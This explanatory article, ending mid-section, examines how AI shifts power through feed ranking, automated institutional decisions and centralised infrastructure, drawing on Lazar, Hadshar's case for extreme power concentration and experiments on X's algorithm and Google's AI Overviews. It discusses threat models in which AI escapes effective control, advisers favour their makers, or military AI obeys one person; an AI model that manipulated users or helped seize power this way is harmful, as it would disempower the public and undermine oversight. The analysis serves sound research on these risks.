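# How AI could shift power by shaping attention, automating institutions and centralising infrastructure

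## What counts as power, and the three ways AI may shift it

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems select which posts and search results people see, help officials decide who gets bail or housing, and run on chips and data centres that belong to a few companies. Whoever controls such a system can affect the people who depend on it, usually without meeting them. Philosophers, political scientists and AI safety researchers ask who gains power through AI, over whom, and who can still stop them. They worry about things that already happen, such as the owner of a social network changing what its users read, and about a possible future in which a handful of people make every important political decision.

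### Power over other people

In *Automatic Authorities*, the philosopher Seth Lazar (2024) separates "power to" from "power over". An image generator gives someone who cannot draw the power to make an illustration. Power over is a relation between people. Alice has power over Bob if she can get him to do things he would not otherwise do. She can make his life go better or worse directly, change the options open to him, or influence his beliefs and desires. Lazar's "automatic authorities" are automated systems that some people use to exercise power over others. A program that ranks housing applicants affects their prospects, software that disables a leased car after a missed payment takes away an option, and a news feed influences beliefs.

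In Lazar's account, how much such power matters depends on its degree (how large and reliable the effects are), its scope (how much of a person's life they reach) and its concentration (how many people one actor can affect). High concentration can make up for a low degree. If ten million voters are split evenly between two parties, someone who moves 50,000 of them (0.5%) from one party to the other creates a winning margin of 100,000 votes, though almost everyone votes as before. *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (Lazar, 2022) makes a similar point about online speech. Promoting or burying one person's post may matter little, but the power to do it to everybody's posts is considerable.

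Alice can also gain power without Bob losing any. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026), which tests how AI models respond when users want help shifting power, distinguishes three cases. In self-empowerment, the user gains power and nobody loses any. In disempowerment, somebody else loses power and the user gains none. In power grabbing, the user takes power from another party.

Political scientists argued for decades about where to look for power over others. For Robert Dahl, as *Lukes on power* (2010) summarises his view, the powerful person is the one who prevails in a decision. He studied open disputes in the city of New Haven around 1960, found that different groups won on different issues, and concluded that no single elite ran the city. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that some people win earlier, by keeping an issue off the agenda. The political theorist Steven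 Lukes then added a third dimension of power, which is shaping what people want so that no dispute arises. He asked whether this was not "the supreme exercise of power" (quoted in Social Theory Applied's *Social theory and the problem of power*, 2013).

An imaginary hospital can show all three. It has money to give extra care to a few hundred patients. Doctors argue over who should be on the list, and one side wins. But if a program draws up the list and measures need by predicted cost, the doctors never discuss patients whose illnesses have so far been cheap to treat. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) describes this step in general terms, with need turned into a predicted cost and merit into a score before anyone makes a final decision. If patients get advice from an AI assistant that steers them away from extra care, they may never want it.

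That last kind of power is hard to prove, because when nobody complains, an observer cannot easily tell real agreement from agreement that somebody produced. Lukes's test was whether A affects B in a way contrary to B's interests, so someone has to judge what B's interests are. Lazar does without that test. He holds that one person's power over another needs justification even when it does good, because it bears on freedom, on people's standing as equals and on a society's ability to govern itself. So he asks what people use power for, how they use it and whether they are the right people to hold it. Both accounts fit a broad definition of power as the ability to change what others believe, what options they have or what they do, including against their interests.

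### Three channels, one chain

AI may shift power in this sense through three channels. *Attention shaping* means selecting, ordering, summarising or framing what people see, which influences what they think about and choose. During the COVID-19 pandemic, many people depended on search engines or feeds for health information, and the companies running them had to decide which sources to rank highest. Lazar thinks the companies' intentions were broadly good, but adds that Twitter's change of leadership in 2022 showed how easily a company's intentions change with its owner.

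*Institutional automation* means handing tasks and decisions of public bodies or other organisations to software. When deciding on bail, some American courts consult COMPAS, a program from Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. An individual could once influence bail decisions across many jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. Lazar points out that Northpointe's chief executive could influence them through COMPAS, for instance by choosing which understanding of fairness the program should satisfy.

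*Infrastructure centralisation* happens when a few organisations or states gain control of the chips, data centres, cloud services and models that AI needs. COVID contact tracing is a familiar example of the general pattern, though it didn't involve AI. Health authorities wanted phone apps to trace patients' contacts, but the apps worked properly only through a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google had developed. The two companies chose a decentralised design, which protected privacy but could not support the manual tracing that health workers were doing. This may have been a good choice, but Lazar objects that it belonged to the public health authorities of democracies. A company whose models and data centres run a ministry's services would be in much the same position as Apple and Google.

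Researchers in different fields study these channels largely separately and rarely measure the same thing. Media effects researchers study feeds and persuasion, public administration scholars study automated decisions, and competition economists and international relations scholars study infrastructure. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose a common measure in *The AI Power Disparity Index*. They found that earlier work on AI and power was mostly theoretical, with little attention to measuring who takes part in these shifts and whom they affect.

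In each channel, people come to rely on a system, and whoever controls its settings can then change outcomes for all of them. That control gives little power if users have a good alternative, if several parties must agree to a change, or if the change has little effect. Reliance can also grow over time. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The answers are usually right, so the driver stops checking them and a year later cannot find the route alone, despite always having been free to ignore the advice. The paper models reliance mathematically, assuming that it grows with use and fades with disuse. It proves that, under the model's assumptions, growing reliance never increases what a person can guarantee regardless of what the adviser says, and may reduce it. The model is deliberately simple,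 and the result is not based on data from real drivers.

### Who could gain, and what holds them back

Companies are the obvious candidates to gain power, since they own most of the platforms, models and data centres. Governments, including democratic ones, can gain power too. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compared AI systems across political regimes and found that the features which enable authoritarian practices, such as centralised mass data and gaps in oversight, do not correspond neatly to regime type. These practices also do not require especially accurate or advanced AI.

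The third candidate is AI systems themselves. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that some advanced systems already function as a fourth holder of power beside people, the state and enterprises, whether or not they are conscious. Lazar offers a more specific test. A system that applies fixed rules is a tool of whoever installed it, but one that can substantially affect people, could have acted differently and is outside anyone's effective control very likely has power of its own. He counts chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude as fairly clear cases. That seems too quick, because a developer can retrain or withdraw a chatbot and so plausibly keeps much of the power.

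Other people normally keep all of these in check. A company has competitors, regulators, courts, and staff and customers who can leave. A government faces elections, judges and journalists, and needs taxpayers, officials and soldiers. An AI system depends on people who can correct it or switch it off. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, list several checks that AI could weaken, including a leader's dependence on colleagues who could depose him and the public's value as workers and soldiers. A LessWrong essay, *Extreme power concentration*, observes that societies inherited the need for many cooperating people rather than designing it as a safeguard. If so, AI could remove one of the main checks on a government without any change to its constitutional rules.

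Spreading AI more widely does not settle the matter either. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that doing so raises the question of whether anyone can monitor and govern powerful capabilities once many people have them.

### Hadshar's case for extreme concentration

In *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile for the careers advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar argues that AI could weaken these checks enough to let very few people make the important decisions about the future.

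Most people have leverage because others need their work and they can withhold it. If AI comes to do most or all jobs, they lose that leverage, and income shifts from workers to the owners of capital. Small groups could also take on projects that now require huge staffs. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs about 1.5 million, and a leader who depends on that many people is limited in what he or she can ask of them. Hiring is also slow today because people have particular skills and preferences, whereas someone with enough computing power could run more copies of an AI worker. Those with the best AI systems would gain most, and if AI begins to speed up AI research, one developer might pull far ahead of the rest.

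From there Hadshar sees three routes to political power. Someone might seize an institution, for example with military AI that obeys one person. A company or country might grow so rich that it could capture or bypass existing institutions. Or most people might lose the ability to understand what is happening and organise against it, because of secrecy, the pace of change, or AI advisers that favour their makers. She calls this last route epistemic interference and doubts it would be enough alone. She worries more about combinations of the routes, since wealth buys influence over information and a confused public is slow to resist a power grab. Her subject overlaps with gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence in small steps as AI replaces their participation, but in her scenarios some humans end up in charge.

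Stead and Hobbs call a concentration of power "extreme" only when a few actors acquire power through AI, use it to disempower most people severely, and entrench the result so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. This goes well beyond ordinary inequality. By the profile's figures, over 800 million people already live on less than $3 a day and almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. Still, no country earns much more than a quarter of world output (the profile says none exceeds a quarter, while the LessWrong essay puts the United States at 26%), and the revenue of Walmart, the largest of any company, equals about 0.6% of it. A large market share is at most evidence that a company has acquired power, because courts and voters still have the means to act against a monopolist that overcharges its customers.

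Hadshar told 80,000 Hours in an interview that if AI stayed at its current level forever, she would expect only moderate concentration of power, within the range seen in history. The case for more extreme concentration therefore depends on future capabilities, above all the automation of most human work. Asked whether the worst scenarios would require democracy to collapse, Hadshar said they would in spirit, though elections might continue without deciding much. She pointed to oil states, many of which represent their citizens poorly and do not depend on their work for revenue. Norway has oil and a healthy democracy, but Hadshar does not claim to know whether this is because its institutions were strong before the money came or because oil supplies only about 30% of state revenue, against some 70% in the Gulf states. If the share of revenue is what matters, Norway's example gives little reason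 to expect democracy to stay healthy in a state funded almost entirely by AI. The interviewer objected that retired and unemployed people already vote without producing anything. Hadshar agreed that values help to spread political power but would not rely on them, because only a minority of the world's people live in democracies and beliefs about who deserves a vote could change fast once AI produces more of what people read.

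Hadshar could also be wrong about the technology or the politics. AI capabilities may level off, laggards may catch up, and governments may regulate and redistribute in time. The profile itself calls extreme concentration far from guaranteed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* sensibly argues that concentration alone does not show that catastrophe will follow, and that anyone who predicts catastrophe has to explain how influence would become harmful and why it would not be corrected. Hadshar offers such an explanation, but most of its steps have yet to happen.

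### How to read the evidence

In a randomised experiment, chance decides who gets a treatment, such as a reordered feed. With enough people, the two groups start out alike, so a clear difference afterwards probably comes from the treatment. This helps with the difficulty in Lukes's third dimension, because the untreated group shows what people would have believed without the treatment. The experiment cannot show that the change went against anyone's interests or that it would last for years.

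An observed case, like the contact-tracing decision, shows that something can happen and how, but not how often. People also tend to write up the striking cases.

Forecasts are evidence of what informed people expect, and they can change a lot with the wording of the question. In a survey that Hadshar cites, AI researchers' combined forecast gave 2047 as the year when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but gave a 50% chance of the full automation of labour by 2116. Expert rankings of risks are also evidence of opinion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, includes the centralisation of power among its risks, which is evidence of expert concern but doesn't establish how large the effect would be.

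Effects on opinion can be measured in percentage points or in standard deviations. Suppose 2,000 people join an experiment and a random half of them read a chatbot's argument for a new tax. Afterwards, 25% of the readers support the tax, against 20% of the others. The effect is 5 percentage points, the difference between the two percentages. (It is also a 25% increase, because 5 is a quarter of 20, which sounds much bigger.) Suppose everyone also rates the tax from 0 to 100, and the readers average 44 against 40. Whether 4 points is a lot depends on how widely people's answers vary, which the standard deviation measures. If the standard deviation is 20, the effect is 4 divided by 20, or 0.2 standard deviations. If the answers also follow a bell curve, the average reader likes the tax more than about 58% of the non-readers do. Dividing by the standard deviation lets researchers compare questions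 that use different scales.

Martorell and colleagues sent the same requests to 24 AI models, which refused 3.1% of those for self-empowerment, 14.5% of those for disempowerment and 23.6% of those for power grabbing. Since a power grab combines a gain and a loss, adding the two lower rates would predict a refusal rate of 17.6%. The actual rate was 6.0 percentage points higher, with a 95% interval (roughly, the range of values that fit the data) of 1.1 to 11.0. So the models seem to resist taking power from others more than its two parts would suggest, though how much more is uncertain. The test measured refusals of single messages and nobody acted on the answers, so it cannot show whether help from AI has moved any power between real people.

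## Ranking systems and social media feeds

Social media feeds show attention shaping most clearly because researchers can change what a person sees and measure what follows. Every feed uses a ranking system, which is software that scores posts and determines which ones appear first. The order matters because people see only a small share of the available posts. The average user of X (formerly Twitter) sees only 20 to 30 posts a day in the feed, according to Social Media Today's *X Publishes AI-Powered Algorithm Code*. Researchers study X disproportionately because the company has published much of its ranking code and they have found ways to experiment on its users without its help.

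### How a feed puts posts in order

When someone opens "For You", X's default feed, the software first gathers recent posts from accounts the person follows and posts from accounts they don't follow that resemble what they have engaged with before, according to the documentation X (2026) published with its code. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, and posts by authors they have blocked or muted.

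Next, a model estimates how this particular reader would respond to each remaining post. In the version of May 2026 it produces a separate probability for each of 15 actions. Liking, replying, reposting and following the author are among them, and so are unwelcome ones such as blocking or reporting. The software multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that reflects how much X values the action, and adds up the results:

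score = sum of (weight × predicted probability of the action)

It then lowers the scores of posts by authors who would otherwise appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the reader doesn't follow, and selects the highest-scoring posts. A final check removes spam and gore. Whatever the reader likes, replies to or hides becomes part of the history the model uses for its next predictions.

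Suppose two posts compete for the top spot and only likes and replies count. Post A has a 0.10 probability of a like and 0.01 of a reply. Post B is more provocative and has a 0.05 probability of each. If a like has a weight of 1 and a reply a weight of 10, A scores 0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.20 and B scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.05 × 10 = 0.55, so B ranks first. If someone at the company then cuts the reply weight to 1, A scores 0.11 and B scores 0.10, so A ranks first, even though the posts and people's opinions of them haven't changed. The weight applies to everyone's feed, so changing it reorders what all users see, though not identically, because the probabilities differ from person to person.

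The weights X uses to rank posts have changed a great deal. In the code that Twitter released in 2023, a reply counted as much as 27 reposts, and a reply that the post's author answered counted as much as 75, according to CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*. By August 2026 a reply counted only as much as five reposts. The Space Lab's *X Phoenix Algorithm 2026 Just Revealed What Gets Reach* (2026) lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 5 for a reply and 20 for copying a post's link. The headline claim that a copied link is worth 40 likes is a bit misleading, because each weight is multiplied by the probability of that action, and people rarely copy links. A 0.1% chance of a copied link adds 0.02 to a post's score, the same as a 4% chance of a like.

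Negative weights are much larger than positive ones. Peter Mick, an X user who reviews each release of the code, lists the December 2026 weights as −55.72 for tapping "not interested" and 0.708 for a like (Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*). With those weights, a 1% chance that the reader taps "not interested" cancels a 79% chance of a like. X changed the "not interested" weight four times between August and December. The company can also act on a post outside the weighted sum. Mick describes labels for posts that fish for replies, which cancel the credit a post would get for predicted replies, although he could not confirm that X has switched this on.

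### Switching the algorithm on and off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, tested how this kind of ranking affects people's political views. The researchers recruited active US users of X through the polling company YouGov in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Each person was randomly assigned to spend about seven weeks on either For You or the chronological "Following" feed, which shows posts from accounts the person follows, newest first. The researchers paid participants to stay on their assigned feed and surveyed them before and after.

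Before the study, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% used the chronological one. The study therefore contained two experiments, one switching the algorithm on for chronological-feed users and the other switching it off for ranked-feed users.

Switching on the For You feed moved people's opinions on current issues in a conservative direction. Compared with people who stayed on the chronological feed, those who switched leaned towards conservative policy priorities by 0.11 standard deviations. They were also 0.08 standard deviations more inclined to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 0.12 more pro-Kremlin on the war in Ukraine. An index of all these questions moved by 0.12 standard deviations (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). The share who found the Trump investigations unacceptable was 5.5 percentage points higher, and the share with a positive view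 of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, was 7.4 points lower.

These shifts are modest. On a bell curve, 0.12 standard deviations puts the average person who switched to the right of about 55% of those who stayed. The researchers found no effect on which party people identified with or on affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and the other one.

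Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on political attitudes (the index differed by only 0.02 standard deviations). This half of the study had more participants than the other (3,759 against 1,206), so a small sample doesn't explain the null result.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry through the accounts that people follow. Participants using For You came across conservative political activists and began to follow them, and the activists' posts still appear when a participant returns to the chronological feed. The researchers checked this by examining what participants saw, or would have seen, in their chronological feeds at the end of the experiment. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to For You than for people who had never switched, an increase of 60%. Switching the algorithm off did not significantly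 change the kinds of accounts people followed.

This explanation is plausible but less secure than the main result. Only 556 of the people who began on the chronological feed let the researchers collect the list of accounts they followed, and even fewer recorded the contents of their feeds. People who had chosen the chronological feed were also a little older and better educated than the rest. Reweighting the sample for such differences left the results intact, but it can't correct for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, that might affect both the choice of feed and the reaction to a new one. The shifts also seem to come from Republicans and Independents, with Democrats barely moving, though the sample is too small to be sure.

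In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Belén Laspra, a philosopher at the University of Oviedo, cites a Pew estimate that 21% of US adults, or about 54 million people, use X. These effects can't simply be multiplied by that number, because the experiment covered active users and found the effect in a group that had avoided the algorithm until then. Most users had been on the ranked feed all along, and nobody knows what they would have believed without it.

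### Why the Meta experiments found nothing

An earlier and larger study found that replacing ranked feeds with chronological ones had no detectable effect on users' polarisation or political attitudes. Academics working with Meta made the switch for some Facebook and Instagram users during the 2020 US election, and Guess and colleagues published the results in *Science* in 2023. The change did alter how much political content people saw, and it made them use the platforms less. A related experiment varied how much people saw from sources on their own political side and also found no effect on attitudes.

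Meta's chronological-feed experiment only tested switching the algorithm off. The X experiment tested switching it both on and off, and switching it off had no effect. If Facebook's algorithm had influenced people years earlier, partly by leading them to pages and groups they then kept, removing it for a few months in 2020 would not have undone much of that influence. The Meta result is therefore weak evidence against a lasting effect from first exposure, and people who cited it as proof that ranking is harmless read too much into it.

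The X result doesn't show that Facebook's algorithm changed anyone's views, because Facebook in 2020 had different content, a different owner and different ranking goals. Gauthier and colleagues point to experiments that paid people to leave Facebook. One in 2018 reduced political polarisation. Another in 2020 reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, but the effect missed the significance threshold its researchers had set in advance. These results fit the idea that what people see on a platform affects them, but leaving Facebook removes friends, groups and advertisements along with the ranking. A direct test would switch on the ranked feed for Facebook users who had never had it, and such users are probably very hard to find now.

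### Reordering the feed from outside

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed only one part of the feed. They built a browser extension that intercepted a participant's For You feed and had a server reorder it, without X's involvement. A language model scored each political post on eight features, such as hostility to the other party and support for undemocratic practices or for violence. A post with at least four of them counted as polarising.

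The 1,256 participants were US Democrats and Republicans who used X during the 2024 election campaign. For the first three days, the extension did not change their feeds. For the next seven, it moved polarising posts far down the feed for some participants and added more of them for others, while control groups kept their normal feeds. Participants then rated the opposing party on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

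On a 100-degree scale, those who saw fewer polarising posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other side than their control group (interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder (−4.79 to −0.17). The researchers equate each shift with roughly three years of change in American partisan feeling, but the shifts are small and the intervals wide. Still, the effects went in opposite directions in the two experiments, as expected if the posts caused them. In short surveys inside the feed, anger was also about 5 points lower on a 100-point scale in the first group and 5 points higher in the second. The differences in emotion had gone by the end-of-study survey.

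Gauthier and colleagues found no change in polarisation, possibly because they compared two whole feeds that differed in many ways. One had more entertainment, more activists and less news, and the effects of these differences on partisan feeling may have been small or may have cancelled out. Piccardi and colleagues instead moved the posts most likely to make people dislike the other party. Whoever controls a feed could also move such posts up or down. In the Piccardi study, about 74% of participants reported no effect on their experience of X, and neither version of the feed significantly changed how much they liked, reposted or visited, so the company might lose little by doing this. The study was too small to rule out a slight loss of engagement, which could still matter to a business with hundreds of millions of users.

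### Does ranking favour one side?

A ranking system could influence people a lot without helping any political party. To test for a partisan effect, researchers usually compare the content of ranked and chronological feeds. In the feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected in 2023, a post was 2.9 percentage points more likely to be conservative in the ranked feed than in the chronological one (a 20% increase) and 1.0 point more likely to be liberal (3%). The ranked feed also had 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists.

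Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, found a similar tilt just after the 2024 election. They ran 1,120 X accounts with AI agents, each playing one of 14 characters with a fixed age, background and political outlook. The agents read both the For You and chronological feeds for 24 days and decided which posts to like and whom to follow. Right-leaning posts were 23.3% more common in For You than in the chronological feed, raising their share from 14.9% to about 18%. Left-leaning posts were 6.1% less common, a difference that could be due to chance. Toxic posts were 39.2% more common in For You.

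The averages don't show that the algorithm's effects differed between left and right. Right-leaning posts increased about as much in left-wing agents' feeds as in right-wing agents' feeds, so the algorithm wasn't simply showing agents what they agreed with. Left-leaning posts fell by 17% in right-wing feeds and didn't increase in left-wing ones. Left-wing agents also got 80% more toxic posts than in their chronological feeds, while right-wing agents got no more. Because For You adds posts from accounts the agents don't follow, the comparison reflects both which posts the algorithm selects and how it orders them.

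Twitter's algorithm favoured right-leaning content before Elon Musk bought the platform. *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026) cites a study by Huszár and colleagues, which found that the algorithm amplified such content in six of seven countries. The same study found no significant link between an individual politician's party and the amplification that politician received, so even with good data the answer depended on what the researchers measured. The paper also reports that pro-Palestinian TikTok posts about the war in Gaza had nearly five times as many views on average as pro-Israeli ones, but a slightly lower median, because a few very popular posts raised the average. Someone could honestly report this as favouritism in either direction. On YouTube, data on what people watched undercut the popular claim that the recommendation system drives radicalisation.

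*The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), an audit of Twitter during the 2022 midterm elections, found that the recommendation algorithm changed the partisan balance of people's feeds, but much less than the accounts they chose to follow did. This probably understates the algorithm's effect, because Gauthier and colleagues have since shown that it also influences which accounts people follow.

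This could happen even if nobody at the company preferred conservatives. Walter Quattrociocchi, a computer scientist at Sapienza University in Rome, told Science Media Centre Spain that the algorithm promotes highly engaging political content, which in this setting was more conservative. The same algorithm might favour the left in a different country or year.

### Evidence that an owner steers the feed

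A preference for one named person's posts is much harder to explain as a by-product. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a commentary from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, reports that earlier versions of the code openly contained a preference for Musk's posts, as well as measurements that favoured Republican over Democratic posts. If this is right, somebody deliberately increased the owner's reach. The measurements are weaker evidence, since a company can track how each party's posts perform without promoting either.

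Data from real users' feeds show a similar pattern. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) compared Twitter users' ranked and chronological feeds after Musk's takeover but before the site was renamed X. The ranked feed gave Musk's account disproportionately more exposure. It also raised the visibility of accounts after he replied to or reposted them, and of accounts that posted more agitating content. Accounts that leaned left, posted more about politics or had a verification badge from before the takeover lost visibility. The paper concludes that right-leaning accounts may owe their gains to agitating posts and Musk's attention rather than to their politics as such.

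This is the best available evidence on the owner, but it does not show deliberate political steering. When Musk replies to a small account, many of his followers look at it and respond, and a model that predicts engagement will then promote the account without any instruction from him. An explicit boost for accounts he likes would produce much the same data. To show that the steering was deliberate, researchers would need something like an internal instruction, or a jump in one side's reach that engagement could not explain.

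Timing also counts against the simplest version of the accusation. The amplification of right-leaning content began before Musk bought Twitter, and Gauthier and colleagues measured the shift in opinions about a year before he endorsed Trump in July 2024. Neither fact rules out steering since then. An audit of X could also find a real bias that nobody intended. In July 2026, MediaPost's *X* (2026) reported that the platform had fixed a fault in its recommendation code that may have pushed content from accounts users didn't follow into their main feeds, and audits done before the fix could have picked up its effects.

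The owner of a feed can change its goals at any time, unless a law or a different design prevents it. Elon Musk does this publicly at X. In October 2026 he announced new models for finding and ranking posts, based on predictions of how long people will watch and whether they will read to the end, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*. This is ordinary commercial steering of the feed, but it could easily change which political accounts do well, whether or not anyone at X intends that.

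### How feeds have changed since 2023

Twitter (now X) published its ranking code in March 2023 and promised to keep it current, but Social Media Today notes that it did not. The next release came in January 2026. By then, Musk was saying that the feed had been "purely AI" driven since November 2025, and X had made For You the default for everyone. TikTok popularised ranked feeds full of strangers' posts, which weaken the link between following someone and seeing what they write. According to The Space Lab, Instagram's ranking is moving in the same direction as X's, increasingly favouring posts that people share over posts they only like.

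X's new ranker is a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots. X adapted it from the published code of Grok-1, a chatbot model from Musk's company xAI. The ranker uses a person's recent actions to predict what they will do with each candidate post, whereas a chatbot predicts the next word. X says it has removed most of the hand-written rules and every hand-written feature, meaning the signals that engineers once chose for the model. A separate service classifies what posts contain, for instance to detect spam or violations of X's policies. Piccardi and colleagues used a language model to read and label posts in a similar way, though for a different purpose.

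This makes bias harder to find by reading code. Anyone who reads the code can see a line that favours Musk's posts, but a preference the model has learned from millions of past reactions is stored in its trained parameters. That preference affects the score through the predicted probabilities, even if every weight is public. In the earlier example, suppose the weights stay at 1 and 10 but the model now puts the chance of a reply to post B at 0.01 instead of 0.05. B's score falls from 0.55 to 0.15, so A wins with 0.20, and someone who inspected only the weights would see no change.

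In July 2026 Musk promised to publish all of X's code after a security review, and to invite outside reviewers to confirm that the running system matches it (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026). The August release fulfilled much of this promise. It included the ranking weights and much more of the filtering code, and outside specialists reviewed the release before publication (Kumari, *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered*). X also began a pilot that lets some users see whether labels on their accounts or posts may be limiting their reach. But X withheld the systems that use Grok to predict whether a post breaks its rules, arguing that spammers would exploit them. Reviewing code before its release also cannot establish that X ranks posts today with the same code and the same trained model.

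The experiments also predate the new ranker. Gauthier and colleagues tested the 2023 feed. Piccardi and colleagues worked with the 2024 feed, as did Morosini and colleagues. The current feed's effect on political opinion could be larger, smaller or in the opposite direction.

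## AI answers and assistants as gatekeepers

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT usually gives a single answer to a question, whereas a social media feed shows posts by many people and lets users scroll past the ones they dislike. Google similarly places "AI Overviews", which summarise other websites, at the top of many results pages. The companies that run these systems are becoming gatekeepers, because websites, shops and political campaigns increasingly have to get through their software to reach an audience.

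### One answer instead of ten links

Suppose a tenant wants to know whether her landlord may keep her deposit. An ordinary search gives her ten links, perhaps including a government page, a tenants' union, a law firm and a landlords' association. The search engine's ordering matters a great deal, but she can see that the sources differ and open the one she trusts. An assistant with web access instead reads several of these pages and writes one paragraph, so the software determines which pages to use, which points to leave out and how to word the rest. If the tenants' union warns of a deadline and the answer omits it, she probably won't notice.

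She could check the pages the assistant cites, but people seldom do. Shi, Gu and Zhu (2026), in *AI Search as an Information Intermediary*, tracked the desktop browsing of US households from October 2024 to July 2025. People visited an outside website in 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions and for 31.1% of Google queries. Over the ten months, 74.4% of households that used ChatGPT had no recorded visit from it to an outside website, compared with 9.6% for Google. Part of this gap is harmless, because many people use ChatGPT for tasks that need no website, such as drafting an email. The 5.4% and 31.1% figures are also not directly comparable, because one counts sessions and the other counts queries.

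### How many people rely on assistants, and what they gain

Few people get their news mainly from chatbots. *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter in the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, found that 10% of respondents use chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, and that 1% call them their main source. Weekly use was 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. YouGov surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets for the report.

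People use AI assistants much more for other purposes. In August 2026, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported that more than a billion people used ChatGPT each week. Shi and colleagues report that in November the company said ChatGPT's search volume had reached a fifth of Google's, counting only ChatGPT requests that trigger a web search.

Unlike a list of links, an assistant can explain an unfamiliar term, translate a foreign article and answer the next question, however basic. Among people who use chatbots for news, 42% ask follow-up questions and 30% use them to make news easier to understand, according to the Reuters Institute. A third said they use them partly to translate news into their preferred language. Checking whether a source is reliable is among the more common uses in Hong Kong and Turkey, where press freedom is poor.

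Assistants may also send visitors to a wider range of websites. Shi and colleagues found that visits from ChatGPT, taken together, were less concentrated on a few sites than visits from Google, and that reference, academic and software developers' sites got a larger share. But individual households did not spread their visits more widely. Different households seem to have gone to different specialist sites.

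I expect the benefit to be largest for people who find ordinary news hard to follow, but so far they are not the main users. In the Reuters survey, 18% of the keenest news consumers used chatbots for news, compared with 7% of people who get news once a day. The survey can't show whether anyone understood the news better afterwards.

### Hiding Google's summaries

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports a field experiment that provides the best evidence on how generated answers affect people's attention. In January and February 2026, 1,065 people in the US installed a Chrome extension that recorded their browsing for two weeks. They were randomly assigned to three groups. The 396 people in the control group used Google as usual. For another 374, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up. Over 95% of people in these two groups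 either noticed no change or weren't sure. The remaining 295 had all their searches sent to AI Mode, Google's conversational search.

The researchers' April draft found that the summaries cut clicks on unpaid links by 38%. Their latest version, revised on 17 June 2026, puts the reduction at 39.8%. According to the trade publication PPC Land, people made 0.37 such clicks per search when a summary appeared and 0.62 when the extension hid it. The share of searches without any click to an outside website was 73% with the summary and 54% without it, a difference of 19 percentage points, or an increase of 34.5%.

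Neither advertising clicks nor the number of searches changed detectably, although the estimate for advertising clicks is less precise. So publishers lost visits while Google apparently kept its advertising clicks. The two groups behaved alike on searches that would not have triggered a summary, which is good evidence that the summaries caused the difference. Summaries appeared on about 41% of searches, so the loss is roughly a sixth of all Google's unpaid clicks to other websites.

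The whole effect came from summaries at the top of the page, where Google put more than 87% of them. Summaries further down had no measurable effect. Google chose the positions rather than assigning them at random, so the kind of question may explain some of the difference. Links inside the summaries did little to make up for the lost visits. Agarwal and Sen's account of their study in ProMarket, a site on competition policy, says these links produced only about 8% of all clicks.

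People without the summaries were just as satisfied with Google, and rated the quality of information and the ease of finding it just as highly. This counts against Google's presentation of the summaries as a service to users, but it doesn't show that they are useless, since a person can save ten seconds on a search without rating Google more highly two weeks later. People also stayed about as long on the websites they opened, and returned to Google about as often, whether or not the extension hid the summaries. That doesn't fit Google's argument that the clicks people still make are of higher quality.

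Results for the AI Mode group are harder to interpret because many of its members left or bypassed the extension. Those who remained clicked less than the control group (0.36 clicks per search, compared with 0.53) and rated their satisfaction 1.14 points lower on a five-point scale. But they had not asked for a conversational interface on every search, and people who choose one may like it better.

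Agarwal and Sen's experiment, which measured where people went, shows that a company can keep a large share of readers away from the original sources by putting its own text first. It did not measure what people came to believe. Researchers had to control the text itself to find out whether a company could also change what those readers choose.

### Where an operator can intervene

The company that runs an assistant can influence its answers at several stages. Its developers choose the text the model learns from and then, in post-training, reward some kinds of answer over others. As with X's new ranking model, outsiders cannot read the resulting preferences directly.

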